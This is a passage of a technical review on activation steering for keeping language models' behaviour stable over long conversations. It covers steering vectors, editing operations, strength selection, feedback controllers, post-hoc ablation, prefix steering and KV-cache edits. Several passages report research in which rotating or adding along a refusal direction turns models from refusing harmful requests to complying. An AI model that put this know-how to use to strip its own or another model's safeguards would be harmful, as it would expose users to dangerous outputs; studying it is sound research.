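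The vectors mostly kept favouring the old letters. In the original format, steering widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the target answer and its alternative by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Under the five other assignments, the gap between the old letters widened by 3.00 to 4.13. The gap between the answers with the right meanings changed by −0.97 to 2.18.

The effect on the old letters came mainly from one small part of each vector, the component along the directions that most affect the choice of letter. This component made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the effect, while the rest kept only 1.0%. When Gao and colleagues instead took activations from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the effect almost vanished.

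They also built a simple kind of optimised vector directly from the gradients of the letter scores. It followed the old letters about twice as strongly as the difference of means did. I expect a similar risk with any vector optimised for particular output tokens.

This result does not hold for every dataset and model. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new assignments, and Qwen2.5-7B also followed meaning more than letters on the taboo questions. The format therefore has to be checked for each model and task.

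Multiple-choice results may also not carry over to free text. Gao and colleagues retested vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly increased refusal in multiple-choice questions but not in open-ended answers, while the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in open-ended answers.

A drift vector could have a similar flaw. If it is learned from replies that break a rule against contractions, it may only change how often the model uses apostrophes. Testing it on conversations with a different rule would help show whether it does more than that.

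### Inputs pushed the wrong way

Even a vector that works on average can have the opposite of its intended effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' scores as the strength changed. A negative slope means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

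On several datasets, this happened for almost 50% of the inputs. The average effect can hide it. If half the inputs move by +3 and half by −1, the average is +1, which looks like a success.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, to avoid learning a vector for "A" or "B", but the same vector still often worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter or was "Yes". How easily a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset and was similar in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, so switching models may not help much.

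They also found that vectors carried over to new prompts better when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for steering against drift, because the vector has to work after the behaviour has changed.

Braun looked in 36 datasets of the same kind for signs that a vector would be unreliable. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences h⁺ − h⁻ pointed in similar directions. In the four-activation example, the differences are (4, 3) and (2, 5), and their cosine similarities with the mean difference are 0.96 and 0.97, so they agree very closely. Vectors were also more reliable when the two groups were well separated along the vector. Both properties can be checked before any steering with little computation, so there is little reason to skip them.

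Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so there may be more than one useful drift vector.

### Curvature

Some steering vectors may be unreliable because they contain a small component to which the model's output is extremely sensitive. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) looks for this component using the loss given earlier for optimised vectors. The paper estimates the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, which measure how sharply the loss curves along each direction, and calls the 15 directions with the most curvature "sharp". A tiny step along a sharp direction can change the output a lot, and in different ways for different inputs.

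To clean a vector d, they subtract its part along each sharp direction e₁ to e₁₅:

cleaned d = d − (d·e₁)e₁ − (d·e₂)e₂ − … − (d·e₁₅)e₁₅

They tried this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with vectors for positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal of harmful requests. The sharp part made up only 1 to 5% of each vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector pointed in almost the same direction as the original (cosine similarity above 0.974).

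Steering with the sharp part alone pushed most inputs (53–100%) the wrong way in all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. In free text, cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 conditions. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vectors were meant to raise this rate but lowered it to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while the cleaned vectors raised it to 88–98%. Reversing the original vector's sign gave only 68% at a layer where the cleaned vector gave 98%.

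The improvement in free text is more convincing than the claim that sharp directions always reverse behaviour. Azizi and colleagues count an input as pushed the wrong way if the unwanted first word is more probable than the wanted one after steering, but this can also be true without steering. Random directions scored 60 to 86% on this measure in most conditions, so a score of 53% for a sharp direction is no worse than random. A score of 100%, as for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, is much stronger evidence of reversal. The original vectors also came from only 20 pairs each, and vectors from hundreds of pairs might have needed less cleaning.

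Billa found that steering works when a direction lines up with the model's output, while Azizi and colleagues found that the directions with the strongest influence on the output do harm. The results may differ because of what each of them tested. Billa wanted to make one particular word more likely, and strongly influencing the output is a good way to do that. A behaviour that has to last through a whole answer probably needs a weaker influence.

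The most relevant finding for long sequences is that the effect of steering grows over the sequence. Azizi and colleagues measured the gap between the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each position. In Mistral-7B, the gap grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens with the original vector and 2.5-fold with the cleaned one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sharp part made up only 2.6% of the vector's squared length but produced nearly the same gap as the whole vector, and removing it made the gap three to four times smaller. A flaw that has little effect at the first token can therefore have a much larger effect later. The longest outputs in their free-text tests were 150 tokens, so it remains unclear whether a cleaned vector would stay stable over thousands.

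## Ways of moving an activation along a direction

After learning a direction, researchers must choose how to move activations along it. The simplest method adds the same vector to every activation. Other methods measure where an activation lies and correct it only as far as necessary. The choice matters for drift because many activations in a long conversation may need no correction, and the others may need more as the conversation goes on.

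In this section v points towards the intended behaviour, so drift shows up as a falling projection h·v. The drift vectors in the previous section pointed the other way.

### Five operations

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, which the steering strength α sets:

h′ = h + αv

Directional ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v, so the projection becomes zero:

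h′ = h − (h·v)v

Clamping moves the projection to a chosen value c. Ablation is the special case c = 0.

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v

A one-sided limit acts only when the projection is on the wrong side of c. A floor raises projections that are below c and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h + max(0, c − h·v)v

A ceiling lowers projections above c, which is the right choice when v points towards drift. Researchers have used a limit of this kind, called activation capping, to keep a model's persona stable.

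Rotation turns the activation to a chosen angle and keeps its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate within a fixed plane. If v and w are perpendicular unit vectors in that plane, and p is the part of h that lies in it, then

h′ = h − p + |p| × (cos θ × v + sin θ × w)

where |p| is the length of p and θ is the angle from v. At 0° the part in the plane points along v, and at 90° it has no projection on v.

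Take v = (1, 0), w = (0, 1), a drifted activation (−1, 4) and a sound one (2, 4):

| | Drifted activation | Sound activation |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | (−1, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Addition of 2v | (1, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Directional ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Clamp to 0.5 | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) |
| Floor of 0.5 | (0.5, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Rotation to 60° | (2.06, 3.57) | (2.24, 3.87) |

Every operation raises the drifted activation's projection, but only the floor leaves the sound activation unchanged. Addition doubles the sound activation's projection. Ablation removes that projection and makes the two activations identical, so later layers receive the same input for both. If most tokens in a conversation are sound, addition and ablation mostly change activations that needed no correction.

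Ablation sets an activation's projection on the drift direction to zero, which is not a neutral value. In the previous section's example, undrifted activations had projections of 1.4 and 2.6, so ablation would move them below the undrifted range. Clamping both projections to 2 would keep them within that range but erase the difference between them. A ceiling of 2.6 would preserve the difference because it only changes projections above 2.6.

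Rotation also changes the second number, which the other operations leave at 4. Vu and Nguyen accept this because, in many current models, each attention part and each MLP first divides its input by the input's root mean square, so only the vector's direction matters. Rotating (−1, 4) to 90° gives (0, 4.12) and ablating it gives (0, 4), and both become the same vector after the division. On this view, ablation is a rotation fixed at 90°, and addition is a rotation that can approach v but never pass it.

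They tested rotation on refusal in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They learned the direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, then steered in 10-degree steps around the circle on 104 other harmful requests. The models went from refusing to complying and back, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. In five of the six models, rotation in a random plane had little or no effect.

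Rotating every activation often made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent, so Vu and Nguyen also tried rotating only activations with a positive projection on the refusal direction. The resulting text had lower and steadier perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model. This result fits the worked example, in which most of the unnecessary change came from correcting activations that were already sound.

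### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The same steering strength has a different effect at different layers, because activations get longer with depth. If an activation has length 20 at one layer and 200 at a later one, a steering vector of length 10 is half as long as the first and a twentieth as long as the second.

Steering usually works less well at early layers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found that steering at middle and late layers promoted words more closely tied to the target concept. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses each layer's vector to classify the examples that produced it, and steers only at layers where the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, is above 0.7. This rule takes little compute, but it measures how well the property can be decoded at a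 layer, and Billa's results show that steering can fail even where decoding succeeds.

Adding αv at each of ten layers can shift the projection by 10α by the last layer, because the shifts accumulate. A floor applied at those layers adds only the remaining shortfall at each one, provided the direction and normal range are similar across them.

Researchers must also decide which tokens to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every token of the prompt, and some methods steer only its last token. Either way, the steering affects tokens the model writes later only through the KV cache and the text generated so far. For drift that begins after hundreds of tokens, steering each new token is the more obvious choice, though its effects can accumulate in the cache.

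Steering strengths (α) from different papers are hard to compare because the effect of a given α depends on the length of the vector and of the activations it changes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used vectors from difference of means and from linear probes. In two of their three models, the probe vectors needed an α about 20 times larger than the difference-of-means vectors for a similar effect. In the third, Llama-3.2-3B, the working range of α for probe vectors was more than 20 times lower than in the other two.

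Even for one model and one vector, a strength that suits one request can be wrong for another. Fan and colleagues steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at up to 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million answers. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense). As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The location and width of the range of strengths that worked varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

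Steering succeeded in only 11 to 23% of answers, depending on the model and method. Success was rarest for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, at 7 to 15%. This suggests that steering may be a poor way to enforce formatting rules, such as a ban on contractions, although Fan and colleagues tested only single requests, not rules that a model had to follow for forty turns.

They also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first six generated tokens or fewer. By using it to choose which strengths to try for a given request, they reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens. These results don't show that a strength chosen at the start will still be right a thousand tokens later.

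### Why strong steering stops working

Two theories from February 2026 describe what happens as the strength α grows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model in which each text has a single activation and a linear map turns it into token scores. They compute the steering vector v as a difference of means. Adding αv then changes each token's score by α × m, plus a constant shared by all tokens. The value m is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average after texts that don't.

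A token gains probability only while its m is above the average m of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with α, so most tokens gain probability for a while and then lose it. For example, if three tokens start at 1%, 9% and 90% and have m = 2, 1 and 0, the middle token rises to about 32% at α = 2 and falls to 14% at α = 4, when the first token has 84%.

In this model, the probabilities of tokens that belong to the target concept peak at higher steering strengths than those of other tokens. So there is a range of strengths where the concept is prominent but the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, even as most of its individual words become less likely.

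Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive how much steering harms prediction in general. They measure this by cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the correct next tokens. For small α, the increase is

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of m among the likely next tokens, averaged over texts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. At very large strengths the damage levels off, because normalisation shrinks everything except the steering vector to almost nothing. The next-token probabilities then no longer depend on the prompt at all. A model in that state could not keep a count or remember a name.

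These predictions were tested on 11 models, from 9 million to 8 billion parameters, with 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The predicted rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts, though less clearly when early layers were steered. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest at α = 0 in every model and rose in both directions. The S-shaped curve appeared in more than half of cases. The main weakness of the evidence for this curve is that the judge, another language model, accepted any word related to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence.

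Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always harms general performance, but their proof assumes a model that already predicts its training text perfectly, so any change can only make it worse. A model that has drifted doesn't meet this assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out that steering could improve it. The result does support leaving activations unchanged when they are sound.

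Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a geometric explanation. They assume that a trained model's activations normally lie in a region of activation space, and that later layers handle activations there reliably. A small move along v stays near this region, but a large one leaves it, and the later layers then produce poor output.

To test this, they separate a model's preference for a concept from its ability to produce a valid answer, which they call utility. For each question they take one answer that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, with probabilities P₊ and P₋:

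preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

If steering changes P₊ from 0.30 to 0.20 and P₋ from 0.10 to 0.02, preference rises from 1.10 to 2.30 while utility falls from −0.41 to −1.27. The model favours the concept more strongly but is less likely to give either valid answer.

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and on ten general concepts. Preference first grew in proportion to the strength, then more slowly, and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. They fitted curves in which a decay factor D stands for the distance from the normal region. For a positive strength α,

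D = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−k)

where α₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the region, and L and k set how quickly the output deteriorates beyond it. For steering vectors, the fitted curves accounted for 93 to 99% of the variation.

The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula for preference has nine adjustable numbers and many smooth curves would fit the same points. The fit also doesn't measure whether activations have left the region. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model has no such region and its performance still falls, so part of the decline may have another cause. In both theories, a large enough correction destroys the output, whatever it does to the projection. Xu and colleagues say that multi-turn reasoning and steering strengths that vary during use need further work, and a method for correcting drift may need both.

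### When the drift keeps growing

A fixed strength works poorly against a drift that grows. Suppose the projection starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 per turn, and the model misbehaves once it drops below 0.5. Without steering, the projection reaches 0.5 at turn 15. Adding 2v at every turn only postpones that to turn 35. Postponing it to turn 50 would take a strength of 3.5, which would raise the projection to 5.5 at the start, when no correction was needed. A floor of 0.5 adds nothing until turn 15, then 1.5 at turn 30 and 3.5 at turn 50.

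The example assumes that drift continues at the same rate regardless of correction. If earlier text causes the drift, as in self-conditioning, early correction might slow it down, and a fixed strength could be enough. If the drift doesn't slow down, even a floor will eventually require corrections so large that they damage the output.

#### Conditional steering

Conditional steering first checks whether an activation needs correcting. One such method, CAST, makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing the activation with a learned direction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual gate instead. A logistic classifier gives each token a value g between 0 and 1 for how much its activation resembles the unwanted examples, and the steering changes in proportion:

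h′ = h + gαv

With α = 2, a gate of 0.9 moves the drifted activation from the earlier example to (0.8, 4), and a gate of 0.05 moves the sound one to (2.1, 4).

They trained the gate on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences and tested it on prompts designed to elicit toxic text. They compared the methods, each at the setting that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output. MERA, in the last row, is a one-sided limit.

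| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Addition with a gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |

The gate improved on plain addition in all three models. It helps because it leaves ordinary text alone, which allows a higher strength where the text is toxic. But g can't exceed 1, so the correction never exceeds αv, however far the model has drifted. In the example of the falling projection, a gate would fix the overshoot at the start but still fail at turn 35. The classifier also has to recognise drift at turn 40 from the examples it was trained on, and Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a direction's meaning can change by then.

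#### In-distribution steering

Vogels and colleagues set the steering strength α according to how far the activation is from the activations on prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where those activations vary little. They use the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the distance that covers 95% of the desired examples. If no α brings it that close, they use the one that brings it closest.

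In one dimension, suppose the wanted projections average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is two standard deviations, so the highest permitted projection is 3. A drifted activation at −1 gets a strength of 4, and one at −3 gets 6, so the correction grows with the drift. An activation already at the average of 2 still gets a strength of 1, because the rule always moves activations to the far edge of the permitted range. If the goal is to hold behaviour steady, moving them only to the near edge, at 1, would be gentler.

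Vogels and colleagues compared in-distribution steering with addition and MERA on six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, and it turns negative if steering spoils more answers than it fixes. On three sets of open-ended questions, about hallucination, short-sighted choices and refusal, in-distribution steering averaged 0.55 across the models and addition at strength 1 averaged 0.32. Much of the gap may come from the choice of strength, since they tried only 1 and 1.5. On the refusal questions, addition at strength 1 scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for in-distribution steering, and produced text with lower perplexity in all six models.

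MERA's results suggest that floors can fail in open-ended generation. When the models had to produce only one token, MERA's average score was 0.32, close to the 0.38 for in-distribution steering. In open-ended refusal, its outputs often collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for in-distribution steering, and Gemma 2 2B answered one question by repeating "Here". Vogels and colleagues attribute this to strong corrections that accumulate over layers and tokens until the activations leave their normal range.

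The limit itself probably also contributed to the collapse, because they had calibrated it on a dataset of spam text messages and then used it for every task. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found no such collapse when they chose MERA's settings for toxicity, although they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text rather than the model's own output. A floor leaves sound activations unchanged only if it lies below their normal projections, which have to be measured for each direction and layer.

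#### Feedback controllers

Control engineers have long dealt with disturbances that keep pushing a system off its target. Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapts their standard tool, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. If e is the current error, meaning the target minus the measured value, such a controller applies

correction = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of errors so far) + K₃ × (change in e)

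where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are fixed weights. Nguyen shows that popular steering methods correspond to using only the proportional term, K₁ × e. That term can leave a permanent gap. Suppose each layer pushes the projection 0.1 away from its target, and the controller then corrects half of the error. The error settles at 0.2 before each correction, because halving it to 0.1 only makes room for the next push. The sum of errors keeps growing as long as any gap remains, so the integral term strengthens the correction until the gap closes. The derivative term reacts to rapid changes and limits overshoot.

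Nguyen reports that PID steering outperformed existing methods across several model families and benchmarks. The integral term seems best suited to correcting a growing drift, but in this method it sums errors across layers, not turns. It can correct a push that recurs from layer to layer while the model processes a token, but to correct one that recurs from turn to turn, it would also have to sum errors over the conversation. That sum could overshoot if the drift stopped or the direction changed its meaning.

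## Online steering, one-off edits and post-hoc ablation

Steering requires choosing when to move an activation as well as how far. A correction can act throughout a sequence, briefly at one point, or permanently, and its timing limits what an experiment can show about drift.

| When it acts | Name | What a success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | Continuous steering | The failure does not arise, or arises later, while steering is on |
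| For the first few tokens | Prefix steering | Early tokens can set the behaviour of later ones |
| Once, after the prompt | KV cache steering | Changing the stored prompt is enough |
| Only at the end | Post-hoc ablation | The direction still drives the answer |
| Permanently | Steering built into weights | The same as for every token, but nobody can switch it off partway |

Ablation is a type of edit, and "post-hoc" describes when an edit is made, so either can occur without the other. A researcher can ablate a direction at every token, which is online steering, or add a vector only at the end. The claim that "ablation didn't help" therefore means little unless we know when the ablation took place.

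### What success and failure show

In post-hoc ablation, the model processes the sequence without intervention. The researcher then sets the projection on the drift direction to zero and asks for the answer. If a wrong answer becomes right, the direction was still driving the error, and the model still had the information it needed. This tests what drives the answer when the model gives it, which may differ from what originally caused the failure.

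Online steering tests whether the failure would still occur if drift never built up. It can also succeed for other reasons, because a steered model writes different text and by token 3,000 may have a shorter or easier context than the unsteered model. Giving both models the same fixed text removes that difference, but it also removes any benefit from having made fewer mistakes, so it makes sense to run the comparison both with fixed text and with each model's own text.

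A failed post-hoc ablation is hard to interpret because the direction may be wrong, or the edit may have been made where it can't change the outcome. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show how little an edit at one layer can do. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten English words with shuffled Spanish translations, so the examples no longer showed the task. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with the correct translations. Replacing the last token's activation at layer 8 and every later layer made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Replacing it at layer 8 alone produced essentially no improvement. In Qwen2.5-7B, on a past-tense task, replacing the activation at one layer produced 1.4% of the improvement from replacing it at all the later ones.

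This is likely because later layers attend to the shuffled examples again and rebuild the old state. If swapping in the whole correct activation at one layer does so little, removing a single direction there could easily fail too, even if it is the right direction.

### A toy model

In a hypothetical example, drift starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 per step, and the model's output is wrong whenever drift is above 1. Without steering, the first ten outputs are right and every output from step 11 onward is wrong. Online steering that subtracts 0.1 at every step keeps drift at 0, so the model makes no errors at any length.

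Suppose a researcher lets the model run for 30 steps and then removes all the drift once. The context still contains 20 wrong outputs, from steps 11 to 30. If each adds 0.05 to the drift at the next step, together they add 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. With the usual growth of 0.1, drift at step 31 is 1.1, and the model is immediately wrong again.

An earlier removal does better. The wrong outputs stay in the context, so their contribution returns at every step, but there are fewer of them:

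| Single removal after | Wrong outputs in the context | Correct outputs before the next error |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Step 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Step 30 | 20 | 0 |

A failed post-hoc ablation does not refute online steering. In this example, drift causes every error and the researcher has found exactly the right direction. Ablating it at every step from the start would prevent all the errors, but ablating it only after step 30 prevents none. The failure also isn't evidence that online steering would work, because a direction unrelated to the errors would fail the post-hoc test too.

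The result of a post-hoc ablation also depends on when and at which layers the researcher removes the drift. If the researcher removes it after the model has reread its context at step 31 but before it produces an output, that output is correct. Editing the last token once at an early layer is more like the removal that failed, because later layers can bring the drift back from the cache. Ablating at every layer while the model answers is more like the removal that works.

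How much the text contributes depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors hurt ordinary models but not Qwen3 with thinking on. A late correction might therefore be more likely to work in a thinking model.

If a model fails to store a name at step 3 for reasons unrelated to drift, neither online steering nor post-hoc ablation will help when step 40 requires the name. If drift caused the failure, online steering that began before step 3 could have helped, but post-hoc ablation could not. Attempts to repair a count after it has collapsed may likewise fail because the information needed is missing.

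A late edit can sometimes recover information that is still present in the model. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies errors in which a model mixes up which items in its context belong together. On four Pythia models, a probe decoded a target from the activation, and an edit towards that target repaired 24.5 to 59.3% of failed trials, compared with 7.3 to 13.6% for random edits of equal length. But in some models the chosen location had little influence. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even an edit towards the known right answer controlled only 0.18 of the decision, compared with nearly all of it in most other models. A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. The test covered one synthetic task and one kind of direction.

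### Correcting a model after it has gone wrong

Evidence from reasoning tasks suggests that delay makes correction harder. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) measures how often a model recovers from an error when it samples new continuations. When its next-token confidence was very high, the model recovered in at most 12.3% of cases. Recovery also became less likely as the model wrote more text consistent with its mistake. The test did not involve steering, but it shows that existing text can make it much harder for a model to recover from an error.

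One remedy is to delete some of that text. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), a classifier checks the activation after each token. If it detects unwanted behaviour, the software goes back several tokens, applies steering in proportion to the detected deviation, and regenerates the text. In the toy model, going back to step 10 would remove all 20 errors from the context. But going back can't undo an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

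A model can sometimes recover from drift without returning to an earlier point in the sequence. In a worked example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit at turns 2 and 3, then complied again at turn 4 after a reminder of the original rules. This is only one short conversation, though, and the correction came through a prompt.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) tests late steering more directly, on logic problems that Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly. The steered and unsteered continuations shared the same first 384 tokens, so any difference came from steering after that point. Without steering, 47 continuations were correct, since random sampling sometimes produces a correct answer. One intervention raised this to 63, and further interventions raised it to 71 and 73. The researchers chose the settings to recover failed answers, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

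Steering more often isn't reliably better. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tests three approaches on 512 problems: steering once, before every arithmetic step, and at still more positions. More frequent steering changed more answers, but the additional changes mostly made them worse.

In simulated conversations, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) finds that corrective prompts triggered by measured drift kept behaviour no steadier than prompts on a fixed schedule. One possible reason is that a trigger responds only once the deviation is already large. The trigger also fired so often that it wasn't very selective, so the result doesn't rule out better triggers. A floor on the projection can respond sooner than a corrective prompt, because it can act on each token's activation before the model chooses the next token.

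### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

A brief intervention might push a model into a new state that sustains itself. Shih and colleagues tested this across layers by adding a steering vector at its usual layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. Subtraction removes the vector but leaves whatever the layers in between computed from it. If those layers turned it into a lasting change, the effect on the answer should remain.

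The researchers used function vectors, which average the outputs of the few attention heads that matter most for a task. They derived the vectors from four word tasks, including the translation and past-tense tasks described earlier, and tested the vectors on prompts with shuffled examples. They built eight vectors for each of the two models and kept the seven per model that had a clear effect.

In all 14 cases, subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect except when done late in the network. Much of the effect first survived at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen (28 layers) and 18 to 25 in Llama (32 layers). Matched comparison vectors began to affect the answer earlier, at layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so the effect that survives late subtraction may not be specific to the task.

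So for most of the network, the effect depended on the vector remaining in the residual stream. This suggests that the vector biased later computation more than it changed the model's state. The size of the vectors also supports this interpretation. They were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the length of that difference, the effect fell to less than 2% of the effect of replacing activations at every later layer.

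This test concerns layers rather than time. The researchers steered the last token of the prompt and scored the answer that followed, so they did not test whether an effect would last through a thousand tokens of output. Switching the steering off partway through a long conversation would be a closer test of drift.

In the same study, the effect of a one-off edit did carry forward. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at that bit's token to represent the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Comparable random edits had this effect in about 2% of cases.

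The model therefore computed from the edited activation even though the text in its context contradicted it. When it continued generating states under the second set of rules, each of the next three followed the edited version in about 86% of cases. By then the altered states were also in the text, so the effect could have come from either the text or the cache. Training had taught this model to read the state from one particular token, and an ordinary model might keep a running total in a less accessible form. The researchers also chose the new value themselves, and a drift direction can't supply that value.

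### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether steering has to continue throughout an answer. Their method, prefix steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a fixed number of tokens. With a length of one, it steers only that prompt token, and with a length of five, it also steers the first four generated tokens.

They tested this on four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks concerned behaviour: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two required the final answer to a maths problem to be in a box or in plain text. The directions came from differences of means. For each setting, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the model's ordinary accuracy.

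Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, with less harm to accuracy. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one but usually preserved less accuracy. Gradually fading or adaptive steering sometimes gave more control than steering these short prefixes, but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy. Ordinary prompting also worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers.

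The comparison may somewhat understate how well continuous addition can work. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, each ten times the previous one, and an intermediate strength might have controlled the behaviour with less damage.

The formatting tasks are the most relevant to long outputs, because the model had to reason before answering, within a limit of 4,096 tokens. The effect of an early edit could therefore appear well after steering had stopped. Zhu and Zhu can't say whether the effect persisted through the altered activations or the generated text. In one example, steering a single token led the model to begin with "Sorry", and a refusal was the natural continuation.

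Steering a single early step can change the rest of a model's answer. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, steered only the first generation step towards a feature linked to written reasoning. Under a prompt that asked for a direct answer, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, and its average answer grew from 17 to 83 tokens. Asking it to reason step by step gave 79.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering barely changed accuracy, which went from 28.7% to 28.2%. The edit probably helped on the maths problems because the model wrote out steps that it could then use.

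A model can decide early whether to refuse, which format to use and whether to reason aloud, then continue accordingly. Drift may be different if new pressure arises at each turn. In the toy model, correcting only the first five steps would delay the first error from step 11 to step 16. Zhu and Zhu note that longer outputs and tasks that need control at several stages still require testing.

Their theory also gives a reason to expect a short prefix to weaken with length. Suppose continuous steering uses strength λ, while a single edit uses strength β at one token. Considering only what one attention head reads from the steered tokens, the two roughly match when

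β = λ × (total attention on all steered tokens) / (attention on the one edited token)

This assumes that the steering vector barely changes where the model attends. Suppose λ is 0.1, the steered tokens together receive 60% of attention, and the single edited token receives 5%. Then β must be 1.2. If the shares later become 90% and 1%, β must be 9. An edit to one token near the start will probably receive a smaller share of attention as the text grows, so a strength that matches continuous steering at token 50 may be far too weak at token 5,000. Using a strength of 9 from the beginning could also do damage.

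Zhu and Zhu checked the formula on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, comparing single-token steering with steering at 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the closest average match. They caution that the strength that best matches one attention output may not be the best for controlling behaviour, because repeated steering also changes later activations.

### Editing the KV cache once

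KV cache steering leaves the activations alone while the model reads the prompt, then changes its stored keys and values at one position. Belitsky and colleagues apply two separate vectors at every layer:

new key = key + c₁ × s₁

new value = value + c₂ × s₂

The vectors s₁ and s₂ are average differences between prompts whose examples contain written reasoning and prompts whose examples contain only answers. The strengths c₁ and c₂ set the size of the two changes.

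A one-off edit to the key-value cache avoids one source of instability in continuous steering, where each new activation contains both the added vector and the effects of earlier steered tokens. Stored keys and values don't pass through the layers again, so the edit stays the same size, though its effects can still build up in new tokens.

Belitsky and colleagues tested cache steering with six models of up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning questions. When the models always chose the most probable token, cache steering beat no steering in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, activation steering in 19, and an instruction to think step by step in only 13. Its advantage over no steering depended quite a lot on how the models chose their tokens. When they sampled their answers at random, it beat no steering in 14 combinations, including only one of the six on grade-school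 maths.

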